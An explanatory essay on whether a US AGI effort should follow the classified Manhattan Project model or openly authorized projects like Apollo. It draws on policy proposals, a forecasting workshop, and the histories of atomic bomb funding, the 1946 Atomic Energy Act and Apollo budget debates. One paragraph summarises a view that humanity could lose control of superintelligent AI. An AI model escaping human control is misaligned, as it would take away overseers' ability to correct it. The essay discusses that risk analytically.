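# Open government science megaprojects as alternatives to a classified AGI program

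## A classified AGI program and the open alternative

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Private companies are trying to build it. Since 2024, some people in and around Washington have recommended that the US government run the effort, or predicted that it will. They usually cite the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bomb, as the model. Others would model the effort on projects that governments carried out publicly, such as the Apollo Moon landings, the Human Genome Project or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Those projects also achieved very hard goals, but with published budgets and open political debate.

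A classified program is a government program whose purpose, budget or results may be known only to people with security clearance. In a publicly authorized project, a legislature has approved the existence, purpose and cost in open proceedings, or several governments have done so under a treaty. The US Congress first passes an authorization, which permits a program and sets its terms, and then an appropriation, which funds it, usually for one year at a time. This gives legislators a regular chance to question what the program is achieving and to stop funding it.

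AGI would be a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military purposes. A rocket can carry astronauts or a warhead, and a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or break in. Unlike a rocket, a trained model consists of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A spy who stole the drawings of a uranium enrichment plant, by contrast, would still have to build the plant.

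### The case for a secret program

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) called on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the commission's top recommendation that year, The Washington Times (2024) reported. To carry it out, Congress would give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would also give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill government orders before those of other customers.

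The commission reasoned that whichever country leads in technologies with a first-mover advantage will tip the balance of power and collect the economic rewards for decades. It judged that the United States was ahead in AI models and advanced chips in 2024, but that China was gaining quickly.

The recommendation contains nothing about secrecy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to the others, told Axios (2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He named both Apollo and the Manhattan Project as examples of the state contracting with industry. He also said the United States should assume that China might at any time turn out to be further ahead than anyone thought, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. In the recommendation, "Manhattan Project"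 seems to refer mainly to money and urgency.

Secrecy is much more prominent in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former AI lab employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. He forecast that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, a facility for handling classified information. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture or contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a prediction of what will happen once officials understand what the technology can do.

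There are four reasons for the forecast. First, Aschenbrenner thinks a startup cannot protect its weights and research methods from a determined Chinese intelligence service, because adequate security would require vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection of data centers on a scale only a government can provide. Second, a lead of a few months in superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) might decide a war, and most of the existing US arsenal could be obsolete by the early 2030s. Third, Aschenbrenner objects to leaving that much power with a company's chief executive when elected governments have long experience of controlling armies. Fourth, a single national project with a clear lead could slow down to work on safety, which companies racing each other might not do.

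Not all of these reasons support secrecy. The risk of theft justifies guarding the weights and methods, but a government can do that while publishing the program's purpose and cost. The argument about chief executives supports public control, which is hard to reconcile with hiding the program from the public's representatives. Aschenbrenner seems to see this. In a footnote, he recalls that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, advises against repeating that, and suggests Senate confirmation for the AGI project's key officials.

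History also gives a reason to doubt the forecast. Steel, electricity and computing all became essential to military power, but the government remained a customer of largely open industries and kept secret only the last few steps, where the general product became a weapon. Nuclear weapons are the unusual case, and whether AGI will resemble them depends on how much work is needed to put a trained model to military use. If a copied model is useful at once, the comparison with nuclear weapons is fair.

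### A forecast of the government's role

In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney report numerical forecasts from a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Because "AGI" is too loose a term to forecast, they asked about a system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. They counted a project as government-led only if the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. Regulating a company's system or buying it after it is trained does not count.

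The participants gave an average probability of 34 percent that, if an American developer builds such a system by the end of 2035, a government-led project will do it first. The experts put the probability at 40 percent and the forecasters at 28. Of the 34 percentage points, 14 went to a consortium of several laboratories under government coordination, 9 to a contract with a single company, 4 each to a government laboratory and to the nationalization of a company partway through the work, and 3 to legal compulsion.

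If the government did lead, the participants saw a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project. Multiplying the two averages gives about a 16 percent chance of such a project. This is the workshop's closest estimate for the classified program Aschenbrenner forecasts, but it is only a rough proxy, because participants weren't asked about secrecy and a civilian department can also run classified work.

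The historical record that Anderson-Samways and Delaney showed the participants suggested a higher figure than their estimates. The two sorted 35 American innovations into overlapping classes and found that the government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects and 57 percent of the dual-use technologies, but only 23 percent of earlier advances in AI. Weighting all the classes equally gave 59 percent. Most participants raised their estimates a little after seeing this but stayed well below 59 percent. Four thought the government would prefer to support private developers. Four thought the system might arrive within a few years, too soon for a slow-moving state to organize a project, and three expected officials to acquire a system only after someone else had finished it.

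The panel had only eleven people, and their average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent. Discussion hardly changed their minds. The result suggests that a government project is neither inevitable nor out of the question.

### Apollo as the other model

The fullest reply to the commission came in April 2025, in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025). Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They agree that American leadership in AGI is vital and that a national program may be the way to secure it, but they object to using the Manhattan Project as the model.

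Their central claim is that AGI will be a general-purpose technology, useful in many fields, as electricity is, whereas the Manhattan Project had one product for one customer. On their account, most of the benefit goes to the country that applies AGI most widely, but a country that treats it as a "wonder weapon" will aim to possess it first. So their program would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it as agricultural extension offices once helped farmers, and pay for uses in health care, education and cyber defense. It would also fund safety research, new energy supply and technical approaches that companies neglect.

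Wide use of AI depends on public trust, which they illustrate with nuclear power. By their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet it lost public support, in part because people associated it with the bomb. They expect a secret, military and centralized AGI program to make people distrust AI in the same way. Such a program would also concentrate power in few hands, which they regard as a danger to democracy in itself.

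A program that looks like a weapons project encourages China to start its own. Chessen and Martell doubt that the United States would win that race, because it would depend on building power plants and data centers, which China does fast. A program framed as peaceful science would be less provocative. This is the weakest part of the case, because an open American program that produced AGI would still give the United States a military advantage, and Chinese planners would judge it by what it could do. The argument from general usefulness is stronger, but it doesn't account for the danger that even one copy of a technology with many civilian uses can pose.

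In their essay, Chessen and Martell incorrectly write that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) "annually", or $100 billion today. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives that percentage as the share in each program's year of highest spending, 1946 for the Manhattan Project and 1966 for Apollo.

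| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Total cost, 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year, 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Average annual spending was much lower than the peak. In the dollars of the time, Apollo received $3.0 billion in its peak year and $19.4 billion over 14 years, or about $1.4 billion a year. A program that cost $100 billion every year would therefore be much larger than either precedent. This correction favors neither model, since the peak shares were the same.

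Some people reject both a classified program and an open one. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares a US national project with a "light-touch" world in which companies carry on under little regulation. They rate the national project better on misuse, because fewer people would get hold of the models, and worse on the risk of war. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases, and would rather see governments build the means to halt development together. Publishing a budget would not address the risk of losing control, though outsiders might notice sooner that something had gone wrong.

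### Where things stood in late 2026

Private companies build the strongest AI systems, and the US government has not publicly announced a program to build AGI. In federal usage, "super intelligence" now covers all AI, because President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The "Super Intelligence Force" that followed in October is a task force under four officials that coordinates federal policy, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026). The government's web page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, lists education projects, a student competition and the Genesis Mission. The Genesis Mission is the flagship, an Energy Department program to apply AI to science. Its director was still pressing Congress for more money in November,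 Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

For now, the US government is a customer of AI companies and helps test their models. The Pentagon's AI portal offers its staff Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The National Security Agency plays a leading role in a voluntary program for testing companies' models, and one of its top officials wants access to all of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Whether the government should take more control is disputed. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to oligarchs, while *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026)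 describes such demands as a reflexive response to every major technology.

None of this rules out a classified program, which would not appear on a government web page. But Aschenbrenner expected the national project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, and no such project is visible at the start of that period.

### Four levels of openness

"Secret" and "open" are too coarse for comparing real projects, because a government can separately disclose or hide a project's existence and purpose, its budget, its milestones and its technical content.

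Openness starts with disclosing a program's existence and purpose, because nobody can question a program they have not heard of. When members of Congress inquired about the Manhattan Project, the secretary of war discouraged them from asking questions or visiting its sites, according to the Congressional Research Service. The commission's AGI program would be open at least at this level, since Congress would have to establish it.

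The Apollo program, for example, had an open budget. NASA published the total and a breakdown, including $6.4 billion for the Saturn V rockets, so critics could see what the program cost and say what else the money might have bought.

A public milestone is a stated goal with a date, whose success or failure outsiders can see. President Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing before the end of the 1960s is the classic example, and anybody with a television could see whether it was met.

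Technical content covers designs, data, methods and results, and for AI it includes the weights. In August 2026 the Energy Department asked researchers and companies for advice on building models with open weights, which outsiders could download, as Bennet (2026) reported in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*. Aschenbrenner's project would guard its weights above everything else. Chessen and Martell, who advocate an Apollo-style program, are closer to Aschenbrenner on technical content than the Apollo comparison suggests, because they call the most expensive AI models critical national assets and want them protected from theft.

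## The atomic bomb program before and after public authorization

The American atomic bomb program is a good case for comparing secret and open government because the same technology came under both within a few years. During the Second World War, the Army hid the program's purpose, budget, milestones and technical content from the public and almost all of Congress. In 1946, after ten months of public debate, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave the laboratories and factories to a civilian commission with a publicly stated purpose but kept their technical work secret.

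### Hiding the money

The government first paid for uranium research in February 1940, when it provided $6,000, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The committee in charge was part of the Bureau of Standards, so Congress was already supporting the work without knowing it, as Pry (2010) points out in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*.

On 9 October 1941, President Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's war research, to find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost. Bush needed further permission before moving to production, according to Atomic Archive. Roosevelt approved a project to make atomic weapons in January 1942 (National Constitution Center, 2018, *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*), and on 28 December he approved full-scale factories. Bush had itemized $500 million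 of spending in a report to him that month, according to Atomic Archive, though the historian Alex Wellerstein puts Bush's estimate at $400 million (Wellerstein, 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). The project cost more than $2 billion.

Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending a request for funds before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The early money therefore came from funds the president could spend at his discretion. The War Department then drew on money Congress had voted for the Army under other headings, chiefly the Corps of Engineers and a vague item called "Expediting Production".

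By 1944 the project had become too expensive to fund with diverted money. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who directed it, later wrote that he had to ask for new money for the fiscal years 1945 and 1946. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall and Bush met with House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. Stimson went through the finances and the construction schedule, Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into the war plans, and Bush described the science. The congressmen agreed immediately and said that the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation.

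Four senators also learned the secret: the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the senior members of the military appropriations subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, who reconstructed the episode from diaries and archives, describes how carefully everyone avoided leaving a record. One senator got his invitation by telephone an hour before the meeting, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going.

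The leaders then had to get the money through Congress without discussion. In Groves's account, which Pry quotes, the War Department told Rayburn in advance where the request would appear in the bill, and Rayburn told McCormack and Martin. The three told a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had discussed the matter with Stimson and Marshall and that nobody should question those items. Congress approved about $800 million this way in 1944, under "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found no question about it. The committee did argue about the training of cadets and the ratio of officers to maintenance staff in the air force.

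Seven of the 531 members of Congress at the time, a little over one percent, knew what the money was for. Pry calls it a myth that Congress played no part in the Manhattan Project, since it could not have gone ahead without the seven leaders. He is right about the funding, but the other members voted for a weapon they had never heard of. Wellerstein's description is closer to what happened. He says officials told a few politicians about the project so that they would approve the requests and keep the others quiet.

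### Growing restlessness

The arrangement soon came under strain when Senator Harry Truman's committee, which looked for waste in the defense program, decided to visit the project's site at Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded Truman to put off the inquiry until after the war. Truman later became vice president, but he learned what he had been investigating only when Roosevelt died and he became president.

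Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was more persistent. He sat on the House subcommittee for military appropriations and paid for his own trips to Army sites to look for waste. He noticed the complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because nobody would let him in. Early in 1944 he insisted on going, but Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, talked him out of it.

Engel returned to the issue a year later. In the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), dated 25 February, Patterson told Stimson about his trouble with Congress. Two weeks earlier, in closed session, he had asked a House subcommittee for permission to move more War Department money into "Expediting Production". He told the members that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several other questions. They raised no objection, but Engel heard about the request and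 was angry that nobody would give him details.

On 24 February, Patterson and Groves met Engel and two friendlier congressmen, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself and could only point to the reputation of the people involved. He said that Bush and other eminent scientists supported it, that the most capable industrial companies were building it, and that Groves worked on it full time. Engel answered that his job was to find out how the War Department was spending public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

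Taber and Wigglesworth suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this to Stimson, and quickly, because the subcommittee's report was going to the House floor that Wednesday. Patterson thought the breakdown would satisfy him "for the time being". He also proposed letting two senators and two representatives, chosen for their discretion, see the two main sites.

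Patterson wrote of "a growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about the project's size and cost and the lack of official information about it. Members had heard a lot unofficially. The project employed 120,000 people and had trouble recruiting enough workers, and constituents passed on rumors of waste and expensive housing. By early 1945 the project's existence was widely known in Congress and its cost was becoming known, but the War Department was still keeping its purpose and technical details secret.

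Groves remembered how much these disputes worried Stimson. In a 1965 interview, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, he said that Stimson's office normally asked him when it would be convenient to meet and summoned him at once only one time, because of a problem with Congress. On another occasion the two men seem to have spent a whole afternoon on a letter to Engel, who was threatening to make a speech about the waste. When a trusted assistant suggested different wording, Stimson lost his temper and sent him out of the room.

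Engel eventually saw Oak Ridge. Roosevelt approved a visit by him and a few colleagues, and Truman approved it again after Roosevelt's death. Groves claimed the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson found no record of what Engel thought and advises some caution about Groves's stories.

The budget therefore had to stay hidden for only a little over a year, from the 1944 bill to the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, and the department was already making concessions by the end. A peacetime program of that size would have to hold off members of Congress like Engel every year. Pry adds that wartime patriotism and personal respect for Stimson made the arrangement possible, and that today's partisanship might rule out a repeat. Edmondson is less certain. In her experience, senior members of the intelligence and armed services committees keep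 secrets fairly well, and some of the CIA's activities still don't appear in the spending bills. She mentions journalist Tim Weiner's theory that the 1944 item was the first American "black budget", the usual name for secret spending of this kind.

### Leaks and spies

The project's security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to its declassified official history (Aftergood, 2014, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South alarmed investigators by preaching about the devastating energy in uranium-235, which they compared unfavorably with the power of God. The investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

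A large number of investigations can reflect vigilance as much as failure, and the figure doesn't measure how much important information leaked. The espionage cases are a better test. Officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 believed that prompt action had kept spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. They were proud of their agents, one of whom had worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects. Soviet agents and sympathizers had in fact penetrated the project, as Aftergood (2014) relates in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, but the people responsible for secrecy did not know that it had failed.

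Pry credits secrecy with keeping Germany and Japan unaware of the bomb program. Wellerstein doubts it deserves much credit, because neither country had an effective spy network in the United States and both missed public clues. He concludes that secrecy hid the program from Congress and the American people but not from Stalin.

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that left out details considered secret. According to Pry, it still helped Soviet scientists separate uranium isotopes, one of the hardest steps. Even with the spies and the report, the Soviet Union had to build its own reactors and factories, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

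### Why the project makes a poor model

Wellerstein wrote his essay because people kept calling for new Manhattan Projects, for purposes ranging from cancer research to nutritional supplements. He thinks most of them just mean a large government investment in science. But the Manhattan Project was mostly an enormous construction job, and its distinctive feature was secrecy. Around 80 percent of the money went to the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only about 4 percent to Los Alamos, the scientific center.

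His first complaint is that the secrecy hid the rising cost, which reached five times Bush's estimate. The overrun itself is not strong evidence against secrecy, because public projects overrun their budgets too, and in 1942 nobody had built such factories before. But because of the secrecy, hardly anyone outside the project could ask whether the increase was justified.

The bomb's change of purpose is a better argument for openness. The scientists who first pressed for a bomb wanted it to deter Germany, which they feared was building one. Germany never made a serious attempt. The people in charge came to assume that they would use the bomb whether or not the enemy had one, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people dealt with wartime policy. Near the end of the project, a group of scientists in Chicago tried to open a discussion, but those in power did not take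 the effort seriously. In an open program, someone would at least have had to explain to Congress why the work should continue after the original reason for it had gone.

Wellerstein also blames haste and secrecy for poor planning. Stimson did not appoint a committee on postwar questions until May 1945. The United States ended the war with no coherent atomic energy policy and the mistaken belief that there was a single atomic "secret" it could keep for a long time.

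He allows an exception for a threat as grave as a Nazi atomic bomb seemed to be. Those who want a new Manhattan Project for AGI would say they face such a threat, so his essay cannot settle the matter for them. But it gives them a reason to keep checking whether the threat is real, because the American program continued at full speed after its German rival turned out not to exist.

Some people who write about AI also criticize the framing. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that the US government needs time to deal with the many dangers of advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had already called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

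Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy useful on one point, the danger of leaving an enormous decision to one person. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a nuclear weapon kills when somebody launches it, while a released model does its damage later, through the many people who use it, and no government has ever released nuclear weapons to the public. A classified program would presumably not release its models either, which would reduce that risk. It would still leave the decisions to a group about as small as the one that decided to use the bomb in 1945, which is the danger Gibbons thinks the analogy gets right.

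### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The people who had run the secret project made the first attempt at a public law. Stimson's committee drafted a bill to create a commission that would take over the work, and it reached Congress in October 1945 as the May-Johnson bill. Truman wanted it passed quickly and warned that many of the people who kept the plants running were preparing to return to their old jobs. Groves, Bush and the chemist James Conant testified that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy.

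Several leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, found the bill acceptable, but according to Atomic Archive, many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge did not. In the House, some members worried that the commission could seize property and sign contracts outside the usual rules. Others feared that Truman would trade atomic secrets for support for the United Nations. Even Andrew May, the bill's sponsor, asked whether the commission could force scientists to work for it. In the most damaging exchange, Representative Charles Clason asked Groves whether the bill would leave Congress "out of the picture" except for appropriations, and Groves said yes.

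The Senate set up its own eleven-member special committee under Brien McMahon, a Democrat from Connecticut. Hearings began in late November 1945, and the Government Printing Office published the testimony, so any citizen could read what the scientists told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). Senators with no previous access to the subject learned quickly. By December, Edwin Johnson of Colorado was suggesting atomic-powered submarines and a sea-based deterrent force, and an admiral replied that submarines might best deliver the bombs by missile. Oppenheimer argued against building any stockpile. Most of the committee disagreed, but he could make his case in public, a few months after wartime officials had disregarded the scientists in Chicago.

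McMahon's bill passed the Senate on 1 June 1946 and the House, by 265 votes to 79, on 20 July. Truman signed the final version on 1 August. The online history *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives these dates. The process had taken ten months, and the program suffered in the meantime. The new Atomic Energy Commission inherited little more than the remnants of the wartime organization when it took over in January 1947, according to *Atomic Shield*, by its official historians Hewlett and Duncan (1972). Public debate probably accounts for part of that decline, but Wellerstein puts more of the blame on wartime officials for planning so little for peace.

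The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave control of atomic energy to five civilian commissioners, whom the Senate had to confirm. The commission would own the material for bombs, run the factories and pay for research. The comptroller general, who audits federal spending for Congress, would check its accounts. Congress admitted in the act that nobody could yet tell how civilian uses of atomic energy would affect society. It therefore included among the act's purposes a program to keep Congress "currently informed" so that it could pass further laws as needed.

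The act created a category of technical information called "restricted data", which covered the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of bomb material and the use of that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the start, whoever discovered it, until the commission released it. This rule was modeled on wartime practice, and Pry credits Groves with the principle that all nuclear research is "born classified". The rule also applied to allies. Britain and Canada had contributed people and technology to the wartime project but could no longer get information from it, which caused a serious rift with Britain.

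The last important provision created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all its own activities. This gave eighteen members of Congress a legal right to know about the program. In 1944, seven members had known about it as a favor from the War Department. The committee organized itself the day after Truman signed the act and began full operation in 1947.

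The act made the program's existence and purpose fully public, which was the first of the four levels of openness. Members of Congress knew they were appropriating the commission's money for atomic energy, but they could not see how many bombs it bought. Milestones were partly public, and technical content remained secret.

According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the act made the president the mediator between the civilian commission and the armed forces but contained no rule on who could decide to use the weapons. The military later obtained custody of nearly the whole stockpile under President Eisenhower.

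### The hydrogen bomb decision

The new system faced its hardest test three years later, when the White House announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, about two years before American intelligence had expected it. One possible response was to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that would get its energy from fusing light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. Scientists at Los Alamos had been working on the theory for years but did not know whether such a bomb was possible. The commission's experts thought it might explode with the force of a million tons of TNT, and that it would probably have to travel by ship or train because no airplane could carry it.

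The commission met the Joint Committee on 28 and 29 September. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, asked for support for two construction projects worth up to $380 million and otherwise wanted to speed up existing plans. McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee, thought this far too little. He believed the country could never have enough atomic bombs. The committee's staff director, William Borden, had drawn up a list of ways to increase nuclear strength, ending with a hydrogen bomb carried by a nuclear-powered airplane.

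Borden was partly guessing. Hewlett and Duncan report that the committee still did not have the stockpile figures, despite its legal right to full information, and Borden complained about this again in the paper that McMahon read out. Lilienthal had a similar complaint about the Defense Department. Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson would not let the commission help decide how many weapons the country needed, arguing that the commission was merely the "producer" and the military was the "consumer".

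The president knew even less. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, asked Truman's adviser Sidney Souers over lunch whether the president knew that a hydrogen bomb might be possible. Souers did not think so. When he checked, Truman seemed to know nothing about it and wanted Strauss to bring the question to the White House quickly. Strauss had already written a memorandum urging a "quantum jump" in weapons to regain the lead over the Soviet Union, but had not found a chance to discuss it with the full commission. That same week, the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez left California to promote the bomb in Washington, stopping at Los Alamos to consult Edward Teller, its most determined supporter.

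The question then went through formal channels. The commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer, met from 28 to 30 October and advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Most of the commissioners agreed. Strauss pushed for the effort, as did the Joint Committee and the military, which Hewlett and Duncan call a "military-Congressional alliance". Truman referred the matter to Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the bomb would go ahead.

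The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 changed how the government decided whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. A civilian commission and a panel of independent scientists gave President Truman the case against the weapon before he decided. The people who decided held public offices, and the public learned of the decision the day Truman made it, whereas Americans learned of the atomic bomb in 1945 only after it had destroyed Hiroshima.

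The arguments stayed secret, and only a few people could judge them. Outsiders did not know how many bombs the country already had, so they could not tell whether it needed a bigger one. They also could not know how uncertain the science was. Prospects for the original design got worse during 1950, and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not come up with the ideas behind a workable one until early 1951. The first test took place in November 1952. A better-informed public might have backed Truman anyway, since the Soviet bomb was a shock.

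Even two decades later, the historians Hewlett and Duncan, who saw all the commission's records, had to leave out the numbers needed to evaluate the decisions on weapons. They also could not explain how the working hydrogen bomb differed from the original design, and they admit that this kept them from giving Ulam and Teller proper credit.

Ordinary budget politics still had some effect on the program, even in the crisis. A condition Congress had attached to the commission's appropriation forbade construction without accurate cost estimates. Contractors used to start building when they had finished 15 percent of the drawings. Now they had to finish 80 percent, which the commission's director of production said would delay a plutonium processing plant by at least five months. Lilienthal asked the Joint Committee to help remove the condition, but few members seemed convinced that it did any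 harm. This is a rare case where an official estimated the delay caused by public control of the budget. A delay of that length matters in an arms race, though the rule presumably also saved some money.

### Overseer or advocate

The 9/11 Commission offered the Joint Committee as a possible model for overseeing the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* notes that some people have called it one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. It had exclusive jurisdiction over bills on civilian and military atomic energy, and was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. It also had information that other members of Congress could not get. Its eighteen members worked on a difficult subject for years and could question officials much more effectively than Engel, who had to argue for a list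 of what the Army was spending on roads and housing.

Critics say that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became an advocate for the program it was meant to oversee. Its conduct in 1949 supports this criticism, because it pressed a reluctant Atomic Energy Commission to build more weapons and a bigger kind of weapon. Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* describes the committee's hearings and publicity as important in encouraging the peaceful use of atomic energy too. Pry admires Congress's role and praises as leadership much of what the critics object to. Pry also recounts approvingly how McMahon urged the Navy in 1945 to start planning for atomic war at sea without waiting for the results of its tests.

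The committee's advocacy does not prove that it oversaw the program badly, because its members could want more bombs and still ask good questions about them. As elected officials, they were entitled to think that the country needed a larger arsenal. But the committee's own importance depended on the program's, and nobody else in Congress could check it. It deliberated mostly in secret and had nearly all the information, so other members of Congress who suspected that it was too close to the program had little evidence.

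The committee ended in 1977. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must now keep several ordinary committees of Congress "fully and currently informed".

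## Apollo and its secret Soviet rival

In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to support landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had put the first human into orbit a few weeks earlier. It later started its own program to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, and for two decades after losing the race it denied that the program had existed. The two programs had the same goal in the same years, but only the American one was public. The countries also differed in wealth and in how they ran their industries, so openness can explain only part of the result.

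### The bill for the Moon

Congress endorsed Kennedy's goal while the Soviet successes were still fresh, but NASA, the civilian space agency, then had to ask for money every year. Late in 1962, Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programs, was short of money and wanted to request another $400 million. NASA's administrator, James Webb, refused because he did not want to risk congressional support. Holmes then proposed taking the money from other NASA programs, including science. Webb refused again and told Kennedy that he would not take responsibility for a program that put the Moon landing above everything else. Kennedy agreed that Holmes could wait for the next budget, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. In 1945 the War Department had moved money to the atomic bomb project with much less scrutiny.

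In March 1963 Webb asked Congress for $5.712 billion for the next fiscal year. This was $2.012 billion, or 54 percent, more than NASA had requested the year before. Nearly 80 percent of the increase was for human spaceflight. By then estimates of Apollo's total cost ranged from $20 billion to $40 billion, and NASA met serious resistance for the first time.

### The debate of 1963

Former President Eisenhower repeated his view that Apollo was not worth the taxes. In a published report, the Senate Republican Policy Committee asked why the government was spending so much on space when the country had more urgent needs. On 19 April Philip Abelson, editor of the journal *Science*, argued that robotic probes could collect more and better scientific data for about one percent of Apollo's cost. He added that the first landing would have even less scientific value if, as seemed likely, NASA did not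 send a trained scientist. He did not think military advantages or useful by-products could justify the expense either.

Many other scientists then took up the argument in the press. Some complained that Apollo was drawing talented young people away from more useful research, and others wanted the money for schools, social programs or the environment. Webb's deputy, Hugh Dryden, replied that nobody at NASA had said the government chose Apollo solely for its scientific value. He was right, because Kennedy had wanted to beat the Soviet Union. Since that purpose was public, NASA could correct critics who thought Apollo was only about science, and they could then argue about whether beating the Soviet Union justified the money and talent it took.

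Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the committee considering NASA's budget, invited ten scientists to two days of hearings in June. Abelson spoke first. The witnesses disagreed about whether Apollo was distorting American science. They came closest to agreeing that the deadline probably encouraged waste and that many other national problems deserved equal attention.

The strongest protest came in writing from Warren Weaver, vice president of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, who listed what $30 billion could buy instead. The money would give every American teacher a 10 percent raise for ten years, train 50,000 scientists and engineers to doctoral level, pay for ten new medical schools and build universities in 53 poor countries. After several more items, $100 million would be left to inform the public about science. Weaver thought $30 billion was "undoubtedly an underestimate" of Apollo's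 cost, but the official figure in 1973 was $25.4 billion. He could still make the comparison, whereas Congressman Engel had struggled to get even a rough breakdown of the bomb project's costs.

On 1 August the House approved NASA's authorization by six to one. After three more months of debate, Congress cut $612 million from the request, leaving NASA with $5.1 billion. The following spring, Webb would no longer tell Congress he was confident of a landing within the decade. He said only that it was possible if everything went well, Apollo Explorer reports.

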